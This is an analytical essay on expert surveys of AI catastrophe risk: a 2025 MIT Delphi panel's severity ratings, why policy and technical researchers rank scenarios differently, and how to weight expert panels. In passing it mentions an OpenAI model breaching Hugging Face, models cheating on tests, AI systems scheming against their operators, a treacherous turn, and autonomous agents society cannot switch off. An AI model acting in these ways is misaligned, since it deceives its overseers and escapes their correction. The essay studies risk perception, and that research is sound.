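To qualify, experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Most (84%) had both. The organisers invited 826 people directly or through other participants' referrals, and 163 of them took part. The other 109 participants seem to have come through professional networks and a public self-nomination form. According to the project's web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included AI risk staff at banks and other large companies, specialists at the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and national policymakers.

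The experts first rated the risks in September 2025 and could revise their ratings in October and November. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) mentions the findings alongside AI security incidents from 2026, such as an OpenAI model's breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, but those incidents happened after the last round closed.

For each risk they knew, experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity. An expert who gave 20 points to "catastrophic" was estimating a 20% chance that the risk would kill more than a million people, cost more than 100 billion dollars or do comparable damage by 2030.

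Everyone did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

### The chance of a catastrophe by 2030

These are the average estimates for the five risks with the highest mean severity, plus misalignment. The last column shows how many people claimed to know each risk.

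| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | Pragmatic mitigations | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% | 80 |
| Misalignment | about 17% | – | 9% | 125 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% | 68 |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% | 71 |

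Saeri and colleagues report that mitigations lowered the figure for misalignment by 8 percentage points to 9%, so it was about 17% under business as usual, level with competitive dynamics. The intervals are wide enough that another panel of similar people could easily rank the top five in a different order.

The figures are high partly because the threshold for a catastrophe is low. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for much larger disasters. The financial threshold of $100 billion is especially easy to reach. One expert argued that AI-assisted cyberattacks already do more than $20 billion of damage a year and treated that as catastrophic, apparently by spreading the threshold over five years. Another pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 each and losing a year's work to AI would also count, even in a future that was otherwise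 going well. The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks may therefore include a good deal of costly crime, which respondents to the 2020 survey would not have considered.

Unlike the 2020 survey's shares, the Delphi figures don't have to add up to 100%, but they can't be combined into an overall chance of catastrophe. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and MIT Sloan's press release for the study, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), warns against adding these up because the categories overlap.

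Misalignment also shows how much a ranking depends on the measure. It has a higher chance of catastrophe than false information, but only false information is in the top five by mean severity. For example, if experts give false information 13 of 100 points for catastrophic harm, 36 each for severe and substantial, 12 for minor and 3 for negligible, its mean is 3.44 on the five-point scale, which matches the panel's result. If they give misalignment 17 points for catastrophic harm, 30 for severe, 20 for substantial, 15 for minor and 18 for negligible, its mean is only 3.13.

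Some comments fit this pattern. One expert thought a single superintelligence would be either aligned or catastrophically misaligned, with little in between. A profession that plans for the worst case would rank misalignment as more serious than false information, and one that deals with everyday harm might do the opposite, even if both agreed on the probabilities.

The mitigation scenario leaves even more room for professional differences. The organisers kept its description short to avoid steering people, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. One expert who rated dangerous capabilities imagined limits on computing power and compulsory testing before release. Another who rated misalignment imagined technical methods for catching AI systems that scheme against their operators, along with slower progress and better security at AI companies. If policy people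 and engineers each assume that the measures they know best will be in place, they could rate the same risk differently even if they agree on how dangerous it is.

### Misuse, war and alignment failure

The 24 categories come from a review of existing lists of AI risks, and they don't match the scenarios in the 2020 survey. Misuse fits best, because three categories cover deliberate harm, one for weapons and cyberattacks, one for large-scale disinformation and surveillance, and one for fraud. Some of what Karnofsky feared from authoritarians would fall under power centralisation instead, but that category also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits.

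Alignment failure most obviously matches "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", which the table calls misalignment, but an expert who feared something like Christiano's scenarios could have chosen several other categories. One expert described millions of autonomous agents producing behaviour that nobody intended, in a society too dependent on them to switch them off. This closely resembles Christiano's breakdown of automated systems, yet the expert discussed it under loss of human agency and multi-agent risks, and listed misalignment separately "for classic Bostrom/Yudkowsky reasons". (Eliezer Yudkowsky is a founder of MIRI.) Worry about alignment failure is therefore spread over at least three categories, which makes each look less important in a ranking.

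Dangerous capabilities, at the top of the table, could involve either misuse or alignment failure. The definition covers AI systems with abilities such as deception, weapons design and hacking, whether the harm comes from malicious people, misaligned systems or a malfunction. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI helping someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. A biosecurity specialist and an alignment researcher could each give dangerous capabilities 25% while imagining different catastrophes, and the results would show them agreeing.

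War has no category of its own. The "weapons and cyberattacks" category includes autonomous weapons built by states, but also lone criminals with off-the-shelf tools. The "competitive dynamics" category covers developers and states racing to release unsafe systems rather than fighting each other, although its name sounds closer to the AI arms race that worries Dafoe.

In their written comments, experts raised war under several different risks. One expert rating dangerous capabilities estimated that AI-enhanced drones had caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in Ukraine. A comment on disinformation also mentioned deaths in that war. An expert rating governance failure gave a 40% chance of catastrophe and used the secret development of autonomous weapons as an example. Someone else included conflict between states among the harms of losing a shared sense of reality, and a comment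 on competitive dynamics mentioned geopolitical tension. Because concerns about war are spread across these risks, even a perfect breakdown of the ratings by profession could not show whether policy experts worry more about war.

### Specialists rating their own subjects

Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may have "particularly heightened levels of concern" about the areas they know. They add that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. They list both as limitations and did not measure either.

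Members of the panel claimed to know more than eight risks each on average, for a total of 2,296 claims. Lack of transparency was the most often claimed, by 163 people, followed by governance failure with 155. Only 34 claimed to know environmental harm. Any tendency to rate the risks in one's own field as more serious is likely to be weaker among people who claim to know a third of all AI risks than among specialists, such as virologists, who have spent a career on one problem.

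A ranking can also hide an own-field effect completely. Suppose outsiders would give a 12% chance of catastrophe to weapons, 10% to misalignment and 4% to overreliance on AI, and specialists in each subject give figures one and a half times as high. The study would record 18%, 15% and 6%, all higher but in the same order. The order changes only if some specialists raise their figures more than others. If alignment specialists doubled theirs and the other specialists gave the same figures as outsiders, misalignment would come first at 20%.

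Environmental harm may be an example of an uneven effect. The smallest group of raters put its chance of catastrophe under pragmatic mitigations at 12%, as high as the estimates for weapons or dangerous capabilities. The other 238 experts were not asked to rate it. The people who know most about the environmental costs of AI may see something that others miss, or those who chose this subject may have been the most alarmed about it.

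Knowing a subject doesn't always make people more worried about it. One expert who had published on AI welfare, the possible suffering of AI systems themselves, thought it extremely unlikely that current methods would create a conscious AI. Another put the chance that this risk amounts to nothing at more than 99.999%. The low ratings may partly reflect the form, because its severity scale didn't cover harm to AI systems. The organisers left AI welfare out of their main charts for this reason. An expert on transparency said that a lack of it mattered to society only because it made other risks worse.

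Specialists in the same subject also often disagreed with one another. The panel differed most about the chance of catastrophe from risks with no track record, including misalignment and power centralisation. Two panel members who claimed to know about misalignment held very different views. One doubted that any AI could yet form its own goals, while the other saw compelling reasons to expect undetected misalignment and thought a catastrophe quite likely.

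### Severity against concern

For the question about top concerns, however, everyone saw all 24 risks and could choose up to three, without ranking them. If everyone had picked three at random, 12.5% of respondents would have chosen any given risk.

| Risk | Share naming it as a top concern | In the top five by severity? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% | Yes |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% | Yes |
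| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% | No |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% | No |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% | Yes |

These shares fit 213 respondents better than 272, because 21.6% of 272 is not a whole number of people. 213 is close to the 214 who completed all three rounds, so those who dropped out probably didn't answer. If so, the first and fifth risks are only 11 people apart, at 57 and 46.

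Competitive dynamics and false information were in the top five by severity but not by concern. The largest difference that Saeri and colleagues mention is for overreliance, which ranked 8th by concern and 20th by severity. Overreliance covers emotional dependence on AI as well as trusting it when it isn't safe.

Overreliance ranked much lower on the list where only specialists rated each risk, whereas an own-field effect would normally push a risk up that list. If the change of respondents explains the gap, people who study overreliance are less worried about it than other experts are. Perhaps the other experts have all met someone who trusts a chatbot too much, while researchers in the field know that most cases end harmlessly. Saeri and colleagues similarly suggest that people may find risks outside their own expertise more salient.

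The change of question could explain the gap just as well. The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy, but not people becoming dependent on machines or losing their judgement. Saeri and colleagues say in general terms that some of the concerns may reflect harms the scale missed. Thresholds such as a million deaths are also easier to imagine for an attack than for a gradual social change. One expert who chose overreliance described such a change, a silent erosion of critical judgement that becomes very hard to reverse.

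People also answered the concern question based on things other than how much harm a risk would do. The same expert deliberately left out highly probable risks that governments and companies would probably fix, such as data leaks. Another chose loss of human agency partly because they expected everyone to neglect it. Both are sensible ways to choose where to direct attention.

A few comments suggest that experts choose concerns from their own work. One expert seems to have picked AI security flaws, cyberattacks and fraud, and explained all three by citing a trend they had seen when attacking AI projects to test them. Another listed three areas of expertise, then chose two concerns from within them and one, competitive dynamics, from outside. But the organisers selected these comments to illustrate each risk, so we can't tell from them how common this is.

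### Comparing employers

The panel would be a poor place to look for differences between employers. Of the 272 experts, 227 gave their type of organisation:

- 102 worked at universities;
- 54 at other research organisations;
- 30 at companies other than frontier AI developers;
- 20 at other organisations;
- 12 in government;
- 9 at frontier AI companies.

The groups are even smaller for any single risk, because people rated only the risks they knew about. About 31% of the panel rated weapons and cyberattacks. If that proportion was the same in every sector, about four people from government and three from frontier companies rated this risk. The interval for the risk implies that individual estimates had a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points, so the difference between the two groups' averages would have a margin of error of more than 40 points. Even if government experts thought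 an AI-enabled attack twice as likely as company experts did, the study would have almost no chance of detecting the difference.

Enough of the experts work at universities to allow a comparison, but they don't share a profession. The paper's co-authors, many of whom sat on the panel, include people at MIT's computer science laboratory, a Dutch institute for law and technology, and a Canadian animal welfare programme.

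### What the data could show

Neither the paper nor its supplement breaks down the ratings by employer or speciality. Saeri and colleagues have put the study's data online, so other researchers could break the ratings down by speciality if the files link each person's answers to the subjects they said they knew.

The most useful analysis would leave out the severity ratings. For each risk, researchers could test whether people who claimed to know about it were more likely than everyone else to name it as a top concern. Both groups answered the same question at the same time, so this would avoid the main problem with comparing the two published lists.

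If specialists in weapons and cyberattacks dropped out at the same rate as others, they would make up about 66 of the 213 respondents. If 26 of them (39%) and 31 of the other 147 (21%) named that risk as a top concern, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 5 to 32 percentage points, so the panel is large enough to detect a gap of that size. Averaging the gaps over all 24 risks would give a more precise answer. Each comparison is within one risk, so differences in the risks' overall popularity wouldn't affect the result.

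A positive result would show that specialists and outsiders differ, which the published figures cannot show, although the difference could still be due to selection.

The severity ratings could support a weaker test, using people who rated both weapons and misalignment. If the two specialities were unrelated, there would be about 39 of them. Researchers could check whether those who also claimed to know about governance rated weapons further above misalignment than the others did. This would be closer to the 2020 comparison, since each person would be comparing the two scenarios. But with about 20 people in each group, and if the differences between each person's two ratings varied as much as the weapons ratings do, the test could reliably detect only a gap of around 25 points or more.

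Researchers should run these tests on both the first-round and final answers of experts who gave both. Some experts changed their minds between rounds, including one who raised their scores for competitive dynamics after deciding that many severe accidents would start with companies cutting corners on safety. If the gaps between specialities were large in September and small by November, much of the disagreement between professions would come from experts not having heard each other's arguments.

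## Why might a profession and a ranking go together?

If policy researchers do give war and misuse a larger share than technical researchers, at least five ordinary reasons could explain it. People may choose to work on the danger they already fear, or learn things at work that outsiders don't know. The examples they see every day may come to mind more easily than others. Their careers may depend on their subject looking important, and they may pick up assumptions and vocabulary from their colleagues.

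Any of the five explanations could account for the split reported from the 2020 survey, so we can't use the split to tell which is right. But they imply different things about when a gap between professions should appear and what should shrink it.

| Explanation | When the gap should appear | What should shrink it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of work | Before people start the job | Very little that happens at work |
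| Knowledge | Over years, as people learn | Sharing evidence between professions |
| Everyday examples | Within months, fading after people leave | Making everyone consider every scenario |
| Careers and funding | Once someone's income depends on the subject | Secure jobs and untied money |
| Colleagues | After someone joins a group | Mixed teams and plain descriptions |

Surveys of AI experts have barely tested these predictions. Studies of business managers, toxicologists and scientists asked about nuclear waste have come closer.

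### Choosing the danger first

A student who is most afraid of a war between the United States and China has a reason to study deterrence instead of machine learning. If career choices like this explain the whole gap, policy and technical researchers should disagree as much on their first day at work as they do ten years later. If new recruits to both professions ranked the scenarios similarly, that would be strong evidence against this explanation.

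Members of a campaign group can see risks differently from other people even if they do the same jobs. Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues surveyed people in Colorado and New Mexico, two states with extensive federal nuclear facilities, for *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes* (1991). Of 947 members of the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, 69% saw "extreme" or "a lot of" risk in producing nuclear energy, compared with 52% of the general public. Most members had presumably joined because they already cared about the environment, but belonging to the club may have made them more worried. Some of the gap may also come from the survey method, since members answered by post and the public answered by phone.

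Fear can also keep people out of a profession. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone may not want to help build it, which could explain part of the large gap between safety researchers and other technical people. It explains the 2020 split less well, because everyone invited to that survey had already chosen to work on the dangers of AI. Within that group, skills may have influenced people's choice of job more than fears did. A mathematician who worries most about war may still go into alignment research because mathematicians are most useful there.

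Political beliefs could influence both experts' choice of profession and their rankings. Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, proposed that some elite groups' concern about new technologies was partly a stand-in for ideological criticism of American society. But Jenkins-Smith and colleagues found that ideology was an important indicator of how legislators, but not scientists, saw the risks of nuclear waste. If AI specialists are like those scientists in this respect, politics explains little of the difference between their rankings.

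People also change their minds after they enter the field. In the 2020 survey, 69% said they had lowered their estimate for superintelligence since their first year, so choice of work can't explain everything they believe. But that figure covers the whole sample and doesn't show that the two professions' views diverged.

### Knowing more

An alignment researcher may know that a promising safety method failed in testing, and a historian of the Cold War may know how badly leaders misunderstood each other in a crisis. If facts like these explain the gap, it should narrow when each profession studies the other's evidence, and specialists should forecast events in their own subject better than outsiders do. So far there is little sign that specialists forecast better. For example, the superforecasters described earlier predicted the results of a laboratory trial more accurately than biosecurity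 experts did.

Greater knowledge may also make people less worried. In *Politics and scientific expertise* (1993), Barke and Jenkins-Smith analysed the answers of 1,011 scientists and engineers, apparently from the Colorado and New Mexico surveys. Those surveys were sent to 1,513 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, so about two-thirds replied. Only 26% of the scientists and engineers saw "extreme" or "a lot of" risk in producing nuclear energy, half the proportion among the public.

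The scientists' views also differed by discipline, with life scientists seeing more risk in nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Each group may have been drawing on what it knew best, since physicists probably know more about how reactors work and biologists know more about what radiation does to living tissue. But the life scientists also saw more environmental risk in general and strongly opposed imposing risks on people who had not agreed to them. That opposition is a moral judgment, so values probably account for some of the difference.

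Machine-learning engineers may resemble the physicists in the nuclear case, who were close to the technology and fairly calm about it. But it is less clear who the specialists in a given AI scenario are. If automated weapons made a crisis escalate too fast for anyone to stop, for example, the relevant expertise would be split between machine-learning engineers, who would understand the weapons, and historians, who would understand the crisis.

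### Examples from the working day

People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. A researcher who has spent the week reading about chip export controls will easily imagine a clash between states, and one who has spent it watching a model cheat on a test will easily imagine alignment failure. If this explains why rankings differ by profession, the differences should be largest when a survey asks an open question, and they should fade after people change jobs. It would be a poor explanation if people kept their old ranking for years after moving.

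The best-known evidence is a small experiment that Dearborn and Simon published in 1958. According to *I'll See It When I Believe It*, 23 middle managers read a long case about a steel company and said which problem a new president should deal with first. Five of the six sales managers (83%) chose sales, compared with five of the other 17 (29%). If the ten sales answers had been assigned at random, there would have been about a 3% chance of the sales managers receiving at least five. If one fewer sales manager had chosen sales, the equivalent chance would have been 13%.

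In *Attention and Organizations*, Jonaityte and Warglien take the experiment as evidence that an organisation directs people's attention when it divides up the work. The managers had all read the same case, so their disagreement didn't come from having different facts about the company. But the sales managers may have been better at recognising a real sales problem.

Walsh re-tested the idea in 1988 and reached a different conclusion. Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997), in *The selective perception of managers revisited*, repeated both the original study and Walsh's. They attributed the disagreement to differences in procedure, because managers see more broadly when researchers encourage them to identify more problems. Outside the classroom, Waller, Huber and Glick (1995), in *Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception*, found that top executives' work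 experience had no effect on which changes they noticed in their organisations' environments.

If AI researchers behave like managers, the 2020 survey's fixed list of scenarios may have broadened their view in the same way and kept the gap small.

Beyer and colleagues also found that the links between areas of experience and what managers noticed were mostly negative. They suggest that experience may teach people to overlook things as well as to see them. Policy researchers might therefore give war a larger share without paying it special attention, because they overlook ways that training an AI system can go wrong.

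Familiarity with a risk could make people either more or less worried about it. Starbuck and Milliken (1988), who reviewed research on what executives notice, explain that experience makes people more sensitive to subtle changes in a subject but also makes them overlook much of it. A fraud investigator who sees AI-written scams every morning may stop finding them alarming. A fair test would therefore have to predict in advance whether familiarity increases or reduces worry.

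### Careers and funding

A researcher who decides that her subject isn't dangerous may have to find another subject. She can avoid this without lying if she checks arguments that threaten her next grant more carefully than arguments that support it. If this explains the gap, the gap should be larger among people on short grants than among people with permanent posts.

Toxicologists provide some of the clearest evidence that employers matter. Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic surveyed 170 members of the Society of Toxicology for a 1992 paper. *Intuitive Toxicology*, a shorter version, reports that toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. Industry toxicologists were also somewhat more confident than the others that animal tests in general predict effects on human health. But when a test was said to show that a chemical caused cancer, they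 tended to be less confident than the others that the result applied to humans.

Other toxicologists also had doubts about cancer results, so this pattern may not simply reflect distrust of a test when its answer is inconvenient. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, in *Intuitive Toxicology II*, wrote to all 490 members of the Canadian Society of Toxicology in 1993 and received 150 replies. While 66% of respondents agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, only 51% agreed that a chemical shown to cause cancer in animals will cause it in humans. The difference is 22 people, and only 21 respondents worked in industry, so they could not account for all of it. Industry toxicologists in the American survey may therefore have taken a common professional doubt further than their colleagues did.

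The Canadian survey also showed everyone the same results from rat and mouse tests of an unnamed chemical, and asked whether it causes cancer. Slovic and colleagues report that toxicologists' technical judgements were associated with their employer, gender and general outlook on society, so experts can evidently interpret the same data differently.

The nuclear waste survey found a similar pattern. Whatever their discipline, scientists at universities or in state and local government saw more risk in nuclear energy and waste than those who worked for federal organisations or private laboratories, or as business consultants. Federal agencies produced much of the disputed waste. But a scientist who distrusted those agencies would have been less likely to work for them, so Barke and Jenkins-Smith's results could be explained equally well by scientists choosing employers that suited their views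 or by their jobs shaping those views.

An employer's interests may affect people's recommendations more than their beliefs. The University of Portsmouth's *Scientists agree chemicals can affect behaviour* describes a survey in which the overwhelming majority of scientists, including those in industry, agreed that contaminants can affect behaviour, but those in industry were more reluctant about testing for such effects.

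These studies compare people whose employers may profit from a hazard with people whose employers don't. The closest equivalent in AI would compare people at AI companies with everyone else. Policy researchers and alignment researchers are both paid to work on the dangers of AI, so both groups would have an incentive to worry, but about different scenarios. Exaggerating in the 2020 survey also wouldn't have helped anyone's career, because only the three organisers could see individual answers. If incentives affected the results, they probably did so by shaping what people sincerely believed.

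### Colleagues and vocabulary

Starbuck and Milliken repeat a story from the psychologist Harry Helson about the 1956 American election, which produced a Republican president and a Democratic Congress. The next day, two colleagues, a Republican pleased about the president and a Democrat pleased about Congress, both told Helson that voters were becoming more discriminating. AI researchers can misunderstand each other in the same way. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts rating the same risk may have imagined different routes to the same level of harm.

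Colleagues may also share a way of arguing. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* quotes Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach to AI safety and a philosophical one. Engineers start from problems in existing systems, while philosophers are willing to reason about very advanced systems without knowing the details. Bostrom's treacherous turn will sound more plausible among philosophers than among people who ask for a present-day example. People at policy institutes may tend to look for historical precedents, and there are many for war but none for an AI takeover.

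If colleagues influence one another's views, institutes that do similar work should differ from one another, and the gap between professions should be smaller among researchers in mixed teams. Bensinger's survey provides some evidence for the first prediction. Average estimates differed far more between MIRI and OpenAI, two largely technical organisations, than in any reported comparison of technical and policy people. MIRI's staff may have influenced one another, or MIRI may have attracted people who already agreed with it.

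Research on managers offers some evidence against shared assumptions as the explanation for why profession and ranking go together. Walsh and others had proposed that work experience shapes managers' beliefs about business, which then affect what they notice. Beyer and colleagues found no sign that beliefs played this role. If the same is true of AI researchers, teaching both professions the same theory might not narrow the gap between their rankings.

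### What the AI surveys can't separate

Most of the evidence from AI surveys fits several explanations at once. One example is the link between knowing safety concepts and worrying about catastrophe. In Field's survey, 15% of the people who knew the term "scalable oversight" well thought we can always switch off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. (Scalable oversight means keeping control of systems as they become more capable than humans.) As with instrumental convergence, it isn't clear whether the knowledge or the worry came first, and people may also have learned the term from colleagues who used it every day.

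Knowledge and everyday examples are especially hard to tell apart as explanations. In both, the researcher has seen more cases of something than other people have. They differ in whether those cases are a fair guide to the danger, which nobody can check because there is no record of past AI catastrophes.

Following people who change jobs would help separate choice of work from the other four explanations. It would help less in separating those four from each other, because a new job brings new knowledge, examples, incentives and colleagues all at once. Field surveyed each person only once, so his results can't separate even choice of work from the rest.

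Researchers would need cases in which only one thing changes. An institute might move its alignment team into the same building as its policy team, giving people new colleagues but the same work. A funder might replace annual grants with ten-year ones, changing people's incentives but not the rest of their job. If the gap between the professions' rankings shrank after the move but not after the longer grants, colleagues would seem to matter more than funding incentives. These tests would be worth running only if a larger survey first confirmed that the gap exists.

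### Expertise or bias?

Expertise could explain the link, since people who know different things can disagree without anyone being wrong. Starbuck and Milliken argue that different backgrounds may reveal different, accurate parts of a complicated situation. In the case of AI catastrophe, someone who has never heard of a route to war gives it no weight, while a specialist who knows of five routes has good reason to rate war higher. On this view, policy and technical researchers differ because each group has noticed something real, and training them to give the same answers would lose information. The reported gap is also small, as one would expect from people who know most of the same arguments and differ only in the details they have studied.

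The case for bias is that expertise requires feedback, and specialists in AI catastrophe have had none because the event they study has never happened. Starbuck and Milliken compare baseball players, who see at once whether they hit the ball, with executives, whose decisions may take years to produce results that also have many other causes. Specialists in AI catastrophe have even less feedback than the executives. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* argues that values and ideologies influence scientists particularly when they work at the limits of their expertise. Even toxicologists, who have experimental evidence, differed by employer in how they interpreted it. AI researchers have far less evidence to constrain their judgments, so their jobs could easily influence them at least as much.

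The direction of the differences could help decide between the two cases. Learning the facts about a danger should calm people about as often as it alarms them, provided their estimates were reasonable to begin with, because anyone who knew that study would make them more worried should already be more worried. If ten professions each ranked the danger they work on higher than outsiders did, knowledge alone would be an unlikely explanation.

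But the 2020 survey compared only two professions, and the two halves of the split may reflect a single difference between them. If that difference was equally likely to go in either direction, knowledge alone would produce the reported direction half the time. A defender of expertise could also argue that outsiders' estimates weren't reasonable to begin with, because people who have never thought about a danger may ignore it. Learning about the danger would then usually make them more worried.

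Even unbiased experts can get the ranking wrong. Suppose a well-read outsider gives war a 1% chance and alignment failure 3%. A policy researcher discovers something that rightly raises war to 2%, and an alignment researcher discovers something that rightly raises alignment failure to 6%. Neither hears about the other's discovery. The policy researcher now thinks alignment failure is one and a half times as likely as war, and the alignment researcher thinks it is six times as likely. Someone who knew about both discoveries would say three times, as the outsider did at the start.

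## What should people who set priorities do when professions disagree?

A foundation that wants to reduce the risk of the most likely AI catastrophe might ask a panel of experts for probabilities and average them. If professions rank the scenarios differently, the averages depend on how many people from each profession joined the panel.

Suppose every technical member of a panel assigns 10% of the danger to AI-related war and 15% to influence-seeking AI, while every policy member assigns 15% to war and 10% to influence-seeking AI. If the panel is 70% technical, influence-seeking AI averages 13.5% (0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 10) and war 11.5%. If it is 30% technical, the averages swap and war ranks first. These figures are illustrative, but Alexander reported the same gap between the groups from the 2020 survey.

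The ranking flips so easily because the two scenarios are nearly tied, which means chance could flip it too. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 18 points, as assumed earlier, a new panel of 100 people with the same 70:30 mix would rank war first about one time in five.

A larger lead is much less likely to depend on the mix of professions. If technical members give alignment failure as a whole 60% and policy members give it 50%, it ranks above war whatever the mix of the two groups. In the 2020 survey, the medians for the five scenarios were within 2.5 points of one another, so the make-up of the sample could easily have decided their order, but it is much less likely to have decided whether alignment failure as a whole ranked above war.

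### Counting people or counting professions

The simplest remedy is to report each profession's answers separately. Readers can then see the disagreement and apply their own weights. In the example, the organisers could tell the foundation that war comes first if policy members get more than half the weight, which is more useful than either ranking alone. But small groups give unreliable averages, publishing those averages may reveal who said what, and the foundation still has to choose the weights.

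Organisers could instead fix quotas, such as 50 technical and 50 policy members. This stops the ranking from changing just because more engineers volunteered this year than last. It also tends to make the ranking more acceptable to the people who have to use it. A study of hospital care, *Prioritisation of quality indicators for elective perioperative care*, cites earlier research in which mixed panels had this advantage but found it harder to reach consensus.

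Quotas are hard to fill, though. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) listed 303 experts, 17.2% of them from industry. Only 76 people completed the survey, and industry's share fell to 7.9%, or six people. Organisers who insist on a quota may have to accept less qualified people from a profession whose members often decline to take part.

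Weighting the answers after the survey so that each profession counts equally avoids that problem. On a panel of 70 technical and 30 policy members, each policy answer would count 2.3 times as much as each technical one. This loses little precision, since the margin of error grows by about 9%. With 90 technical and 10 policy members, it would grow by about 67%, because ten people's answers would make up half the result.

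Equal weighting also depends on what counts as a profession. If half of the 30 policy members work on governance and half on security, counting them as two professions gives their shared view two-thirds of the weight. The table shows the effect on the same 100 answers.

| Method | War | Influence-seeking AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all members | 11.5% | 13.5% |
| Median of all members | 10% | 15% |
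| Equal weight for two professions | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Equal weight for three professions | 13.3% | 11.7% |

The policy members' answers don't affect the median, because everyone in each group gives the same answer and the technical members are the majority. In a real panel, the groups' answers would overlap, so the median would be less extreme.

None of these methods uses evidence about which profession is right. Weighting engineers by their numbers in the field, or giving them exactly half the votes, doesn't account for how well they judge its dangers. Organisers should at least choose the professions and weights before they see the answers, and publish each profession's average alongside the combined one.

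### Weighting experts by their record

A more ambitious remedy is to give more weight to people who have judged well before. In a method called the Classical Model, experts give ranges as answers to the questions of interest and to calibration questions from their field, whose true answers the organisers know or will soon learn. Experts get a lower accuracy score if the truth falls outside their ranges more often than bad luck would explain, and a higher informativeness score if their ranges are narrow. Their weight depends on the product of the two scores, and experts below a chosen level of accuracy get no weight.

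Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared weighting experts by their performance on calibration questions with weighting them equally. They used 33 studies with panels of 4 to 21 experts. Performance weights did better in 32 of the studies, but on the same questions used to set the weights. For a fairer test, they set the weights with 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights then did better in 26 of the 33 studies on an index that combines accuracy and informativeness.

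Performance-based weights outperformed equal weights because their combined ranges were about twice as informative, although their statistical accuracy was only about 75% of the equal-weight value. A foundation worried about overlooking a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the wider, more accurate ranges that equal weights produce. There is still a good case for testing experts, since *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in these studies were statistically accurate.

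Calibration questions are hard to find for AI catastrophe. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to identify. The Forecasting Research Institute could score only 38 of the 172 questions in its 2022 tournament. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well on those 38, so weighting the two groups by their record would have changed little.

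The choice of calibration questions could also favour one profession. Engineers might do better on questions about next year's AI benchmarks, and policy researchers on questions about next year's arms-control talks. A test with 70% benchmark questions could then favour technical people, just as a panel with 70% technical members does. Performance weights are worth trying on a balanced set of questions as a check, but they aren't yet a neutral way to settle disputes between professions.

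### Exchanging reasons

All these methods take people's answers as given. If professions disagree because they know different things, as the last section suggested they might, it would be better for them to share what they know before anyone averages the answers.

Showing people another group's ratings may not be enough. *Three nested RCTs of dual or single stakeholder feedback within Delphi surveys* (Brookes, Macefield and colleagues, 2015) reports three randomised trials in which patients and health professionals chose which outcomes surgical studies should measure. Between rounds, some participants saw only their own group's ratings, and others saw both groups' ratings separately. Participants changed their ratings equally often and by similar amounts with either kind of feedback. People can move equally far in different directions, so this doesn't show whether the groups ended up closer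 together.

*Core outcome set development* (Macefield, Blencowe and colleagues, 2013) describes a survey of this kind for oesophageal cancer surgery, in which 185 patients and 126 professionals rated 67 items. With so many items, a few columns of other people's scores probably give respondents little reason to reconsider their rating of any one.

Written reasons might work better, but they barely changed the two groups' forecasts in the 2022 tournament. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that this happened even though the organisers rewarded explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The biosecurity forecasters who did converge also had a laboratory trial to learn from.

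People who set priorities could ask the professions to look for evidence together. Saeri and colleagues propose adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views first agree on what would change their minds and then investigate it. A deterrence scholar and an alignment researcher might not settle how likely an AI-related war is, but they could agree on a war game to test whether automated advice makes officers escalate faster.

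Even a failed exchange can be useful if it shows that people were only classifying the same events differently. The main drawbacks are the time it takes and the risk that a confident or senior person wins the argument without better evidence. Anonymous written exchanges reduce that risk, and organisers should keep people's original answers so that others can see what changed after the discussion.

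### Riché and Clarke on what the 2020 survey implies

Even if the foundation has a combined set of probabilities it trusts, it still has to use them to decide how to spend its money. A reader of the 2020 survey disagreed with Clarke, one of its organisers, about whether that was possible.

In March 2023, Maxime Riché commented under *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* that the survey's results had surprising implications. He had matched each scenario to a field of work that would make it less likely, such as AI alignment or cooperation. Judged on importance alone, cooperation came out half as valuable as "hard AI alignment", and "partial/naive alignment" came out equal to it. His results were similar when he assumed some scenarios would happen before others.

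Clarke doubted that the results could support this. Respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and fields didn't match scenarios one to one. Better cooperation, for example, would probably make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. He also thought that comparing whole fields made little sense and that people should compare specific plans.

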